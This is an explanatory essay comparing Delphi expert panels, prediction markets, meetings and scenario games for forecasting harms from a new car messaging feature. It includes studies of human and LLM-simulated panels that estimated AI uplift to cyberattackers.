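| Estimate, talk, estimate again | 5.9 | Best on most counts |
| Prediction market | 7.1 | Hardest and least satisfying |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.2 | Cooperative, but the least confidence in the answers |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Delphi was not significantly worse than a meeting on any question and was better on two. It was also the only method that significantly improved on averaging the estimates people had made beforehand. The setting favored the meetings, since none of the students had a boss in the room. A field experiment in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* likewise found that markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term questions. Green, Armstrong and Graefe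 (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, point out that Delphi gives users a written record of reasons, whereas a market gives them a price.

Most of these experiments used students and almanac questions, and many left out the reasons that panellists are supposed to exchange. That may make Delphi look worse than it is. It also means they provide little evidence about forecasts of what people will do with a product that doesn't exist.

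### RAND's own critic

RAND later published a harsh attack on its own method. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) examined about 150 studies and called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". Many questions were too vague for anyone to say what the answers meant, and experts often did no better than laymen. Panellists made snap judgements on complicated subjects. Sackman thought that showing them the group's answer swayed their own, and that organisers then reported the result as consensus. Sackman wanted companies and governments to stop using Delphi until somebody had validated it, but allowed that it might be useful for exploring a problem informally.

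Dalkey had been almost as frank about the snap judgements, describing Delphi as a quick way to "cream the tops of the heads" of knowledgeable people. Later experiments counter part of Sackman's case, because the group's estimate usually improves on questions with known answers. They don't address the complaint that most real panels make forecasts that nobody later checks.

### Letting the experts talk

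Some newer procedures keep the private estimates but let experts talk between rounds. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes one of these, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first study the question and estimate alone. The organisers then show everyone the anonymous estimates, a facilitator leads a discussion, and each expert makes a second private estimate. The organisers pool the second set. Discussion lets experts discover that they had understood a question differently, which they might never learn from anonymous numbers.

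*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a trial in which 76 people, working in eight groups, estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Their knowledge of the reef varied, and the researchers scored their answers after the events. Everyone took part remotely, which matters because conservation projects can rarely pay for face-to-face sessions or a trained facilitator, according to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018). Product teams often have the same difficulty.

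The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger exercise, tested whether debate could bring forecasters to agree about dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. It ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 forecasters were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and the rules rewarded them for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

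The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would lead the two groups to a shared estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not converge. Dalkey's students had converged after a single round, but they had little reason to defend a guess about telephones in Africa. People who have spent years on a subject may keep their view after reading the same feedback.

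Checking the forecasts against outcomes hasn't settled the dispute either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers scored the 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. That result is no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for the rest of the century. It is therefore unsurprising if a product team still disagrees after an hour's debrief, and the team should write down both views with their reasons.

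### Panels on AI, human and simulated

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes two human panels that estimated in 2025 how much AI would help cyberattackers. Murray and colleagues told cybersecurity experts to assume that attackers without AI would succeed in developing a piece of malware 25% of the time. The experts then estimated the success rate for attackers with a language model that could solve hacking exercises up to a given difficulty. Barrett and colleagues had experts make estimates for the steps of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

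Both panels broke a large fear into smaller questions. For the urgent mark, the carmaker could ask separately how many employers would learn about it, how many of them would overuse it, and how often an extra message would cause a crash. Each answer is easier to check than a single guess about crashes.

Lorenz and Fritz asked whether language models could replace such panels. They gave one model five expert personas and had each persona make a separate estimate and explain it in writing. Another instance of the model acted as facilitator. Nobody knows the true answer to most risk questions, so they also had the panel estimate figures they could check, the success rates of AI systems on three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one success rate, showed the panel the others, and asked for the missing number.

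Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. The panels' own ranges were less reliable, containing the true figure in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the tasks. The checkable test used a single round, so it shows that the models estimate well but not that Delphi's feedback improves their estimates. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

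The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities, but a gap remained on part of the ransomware study. Lorenz and Fritz read the written reasons and traced the gap to an ambiguous question. The answers became consistent once they reworded it. Sackman had complained about ambiguous questions 50 years earlier. A team could run a cheap simulated panel just to find such questions before putting them to experts.

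It is less clear that personas supply different opinions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used a panel of 50 copies of one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and gave them 40 job titles such as "Economist - Macroeconomics", so ten titles appeared twice. Rowe and Wright recommend panellists whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem. A job title can change what a model focuses on, but it can't add expert G's years at the courier firm. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) proposes simulated panels partly because human experts bring personal bias. But models learn from what people write, and if a model has absorbed a bias, all 50 copies will share it.

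### What each method is good at

| | Scenario games | Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Whoever is at the table | People the organiser picks for their knowledge |
| How they exchange views | Aloud, with faces and names | In writing, without names |
| A harm nobody expected | Can appear on any turn | Appears only in an open round or a comment |
| Likelihood | No estimate, and a vivid story distorts any guess | A median with a spread |
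| Record | The scribe's notes, if there are any | Each person's estimates, round by round, often with reasons |
| Time | About an hour | Three to four months for a typical study, though simple versions fit into an hour |

Nobody is an expert on the urgent mark, because nobody has used one. But a school secretary already knows how schools send messages, and an insurer knows which crashes lead to claims. Rowe and Wright cite evidence that experts are better at judging the present than at predicting change. Organisers of a panel or a game about a new product should therefore look for people with detailed knowledge of a setting it would affect.

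Delphi's anonymity can make it easier to speak up, but a game can prompt people to recall incidents and lets others question them immediately. Graefe and Armstrong's students felt freer to take part in Delphi than in meetings, and a junior engineer could tell an anonymous panel that a senior colleague's design is dangerous. In the game, a card prompted the story of the robot that killed its operator, and colleagues could question the man who told it on the spot. A Delphi panellist can report a fatal accident in a comment box, but only if a question brings it to mind, and the others can't ask about it until the next round.

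The cost of an expert study depends mostly on how long it takes. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, with specialists who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The US regulator used several hundred experts over several years to assess five nuclear plants. Much of that time is spent recruiting people and waiting for replies. Graefe and Armstrong's groups finished two rounds in an hour because everybody was at a computer at the same time. Five colleagues could do the same in five person-hours, about as much time as a long game takes.

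### A game first, then a Delphi

Games and Delphi panels can make up for each other's weaknesses. Players can invent a manager who marks everything urgent, but the story will make him seem more likely than he is. A panel can estimate how many managers would do it, but only if somebody has thought to ask. Rowe and Wright found that experiments on Delphi always skipped the open first round, so they tested how well panels answer questions but not how well they choose them. A game could serve as that first round.

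The scribe would start by merging duplicate harms and removing Maria from them. Rowe and Wright advise organisers to define terms briefly, avoid emotive words and irrelevant details, and ask for frequencies. "How likely are bullying managers to exploit the urgent mark?" breaks most of these rules. A version of the earlier 5% question follows them better: "Of 1,000 employers whose staff drive this car, how many will put the mark on more than 5% of their messages in the first year?"

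The panel should have five to 20 members, mostly people who didn't play, since players have already imagined the harms at length. Each member works alone to estimate how likely each harm is, gives a reason, and adds any harm missing from the list. In the next round, members see the median, the spread and all the reasons, and estimate again. If each question takes three minutes, 30 harms take an hour and a half per round and ten take half an hour. Panellists tend to drop out as rounds go on, so the team should ask only about harms whose likelihood would change a decision.

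Dalkey's paper contains the best objection to this plan. It divides what decision-makers hear into knowledge, opinion and speculation, and places Delphi's material under opinion, for which people have some evidence. Speculation has little or no evidence behind it, and Dalkey doubted the value of giving decision-makers "refined speculation". Many lines from a game are speculation. A panel can sensibly estimate how employers will use a priority signal, because priority signals exist. But if the panellists can offer no reason or comparison for their numbers, the team should leave the harm without a probability and look for a warning sign.

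The idea of combining play with expert panels is almost as old as Delphi. Olaf Helmer, who developed Delphi with Dalkey, also wanted experts to act out the roles of decision-makers in simulated conflicts. In *Analysis of the Future* (1967), quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, he argued that facing an intelligent opponent makes even a narrow specialist consider things that would not normally affect their opinions. Helmer co-founded the institute in 1968. In 2008 it ran Superstruct, a game whose stories an expert panel could have sorted and weighed.

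None of the Delphi experiments described above took its questions from a game, so the benefit of running a game before a Delphi study is an inference from what each method does alone. A carmaker could test it by giving one panel the harms from a game and having another panel name its own in an open round. After the first year of sales, the carmaker would check both lists against complaints and the cars' logs.

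A game can also use reasons from an expert elicitation. If expert G writes that every job at the courier firm was urgent, the median will barely reflect it, but the scribe can copy the sentence onto a card and open the next game with it.
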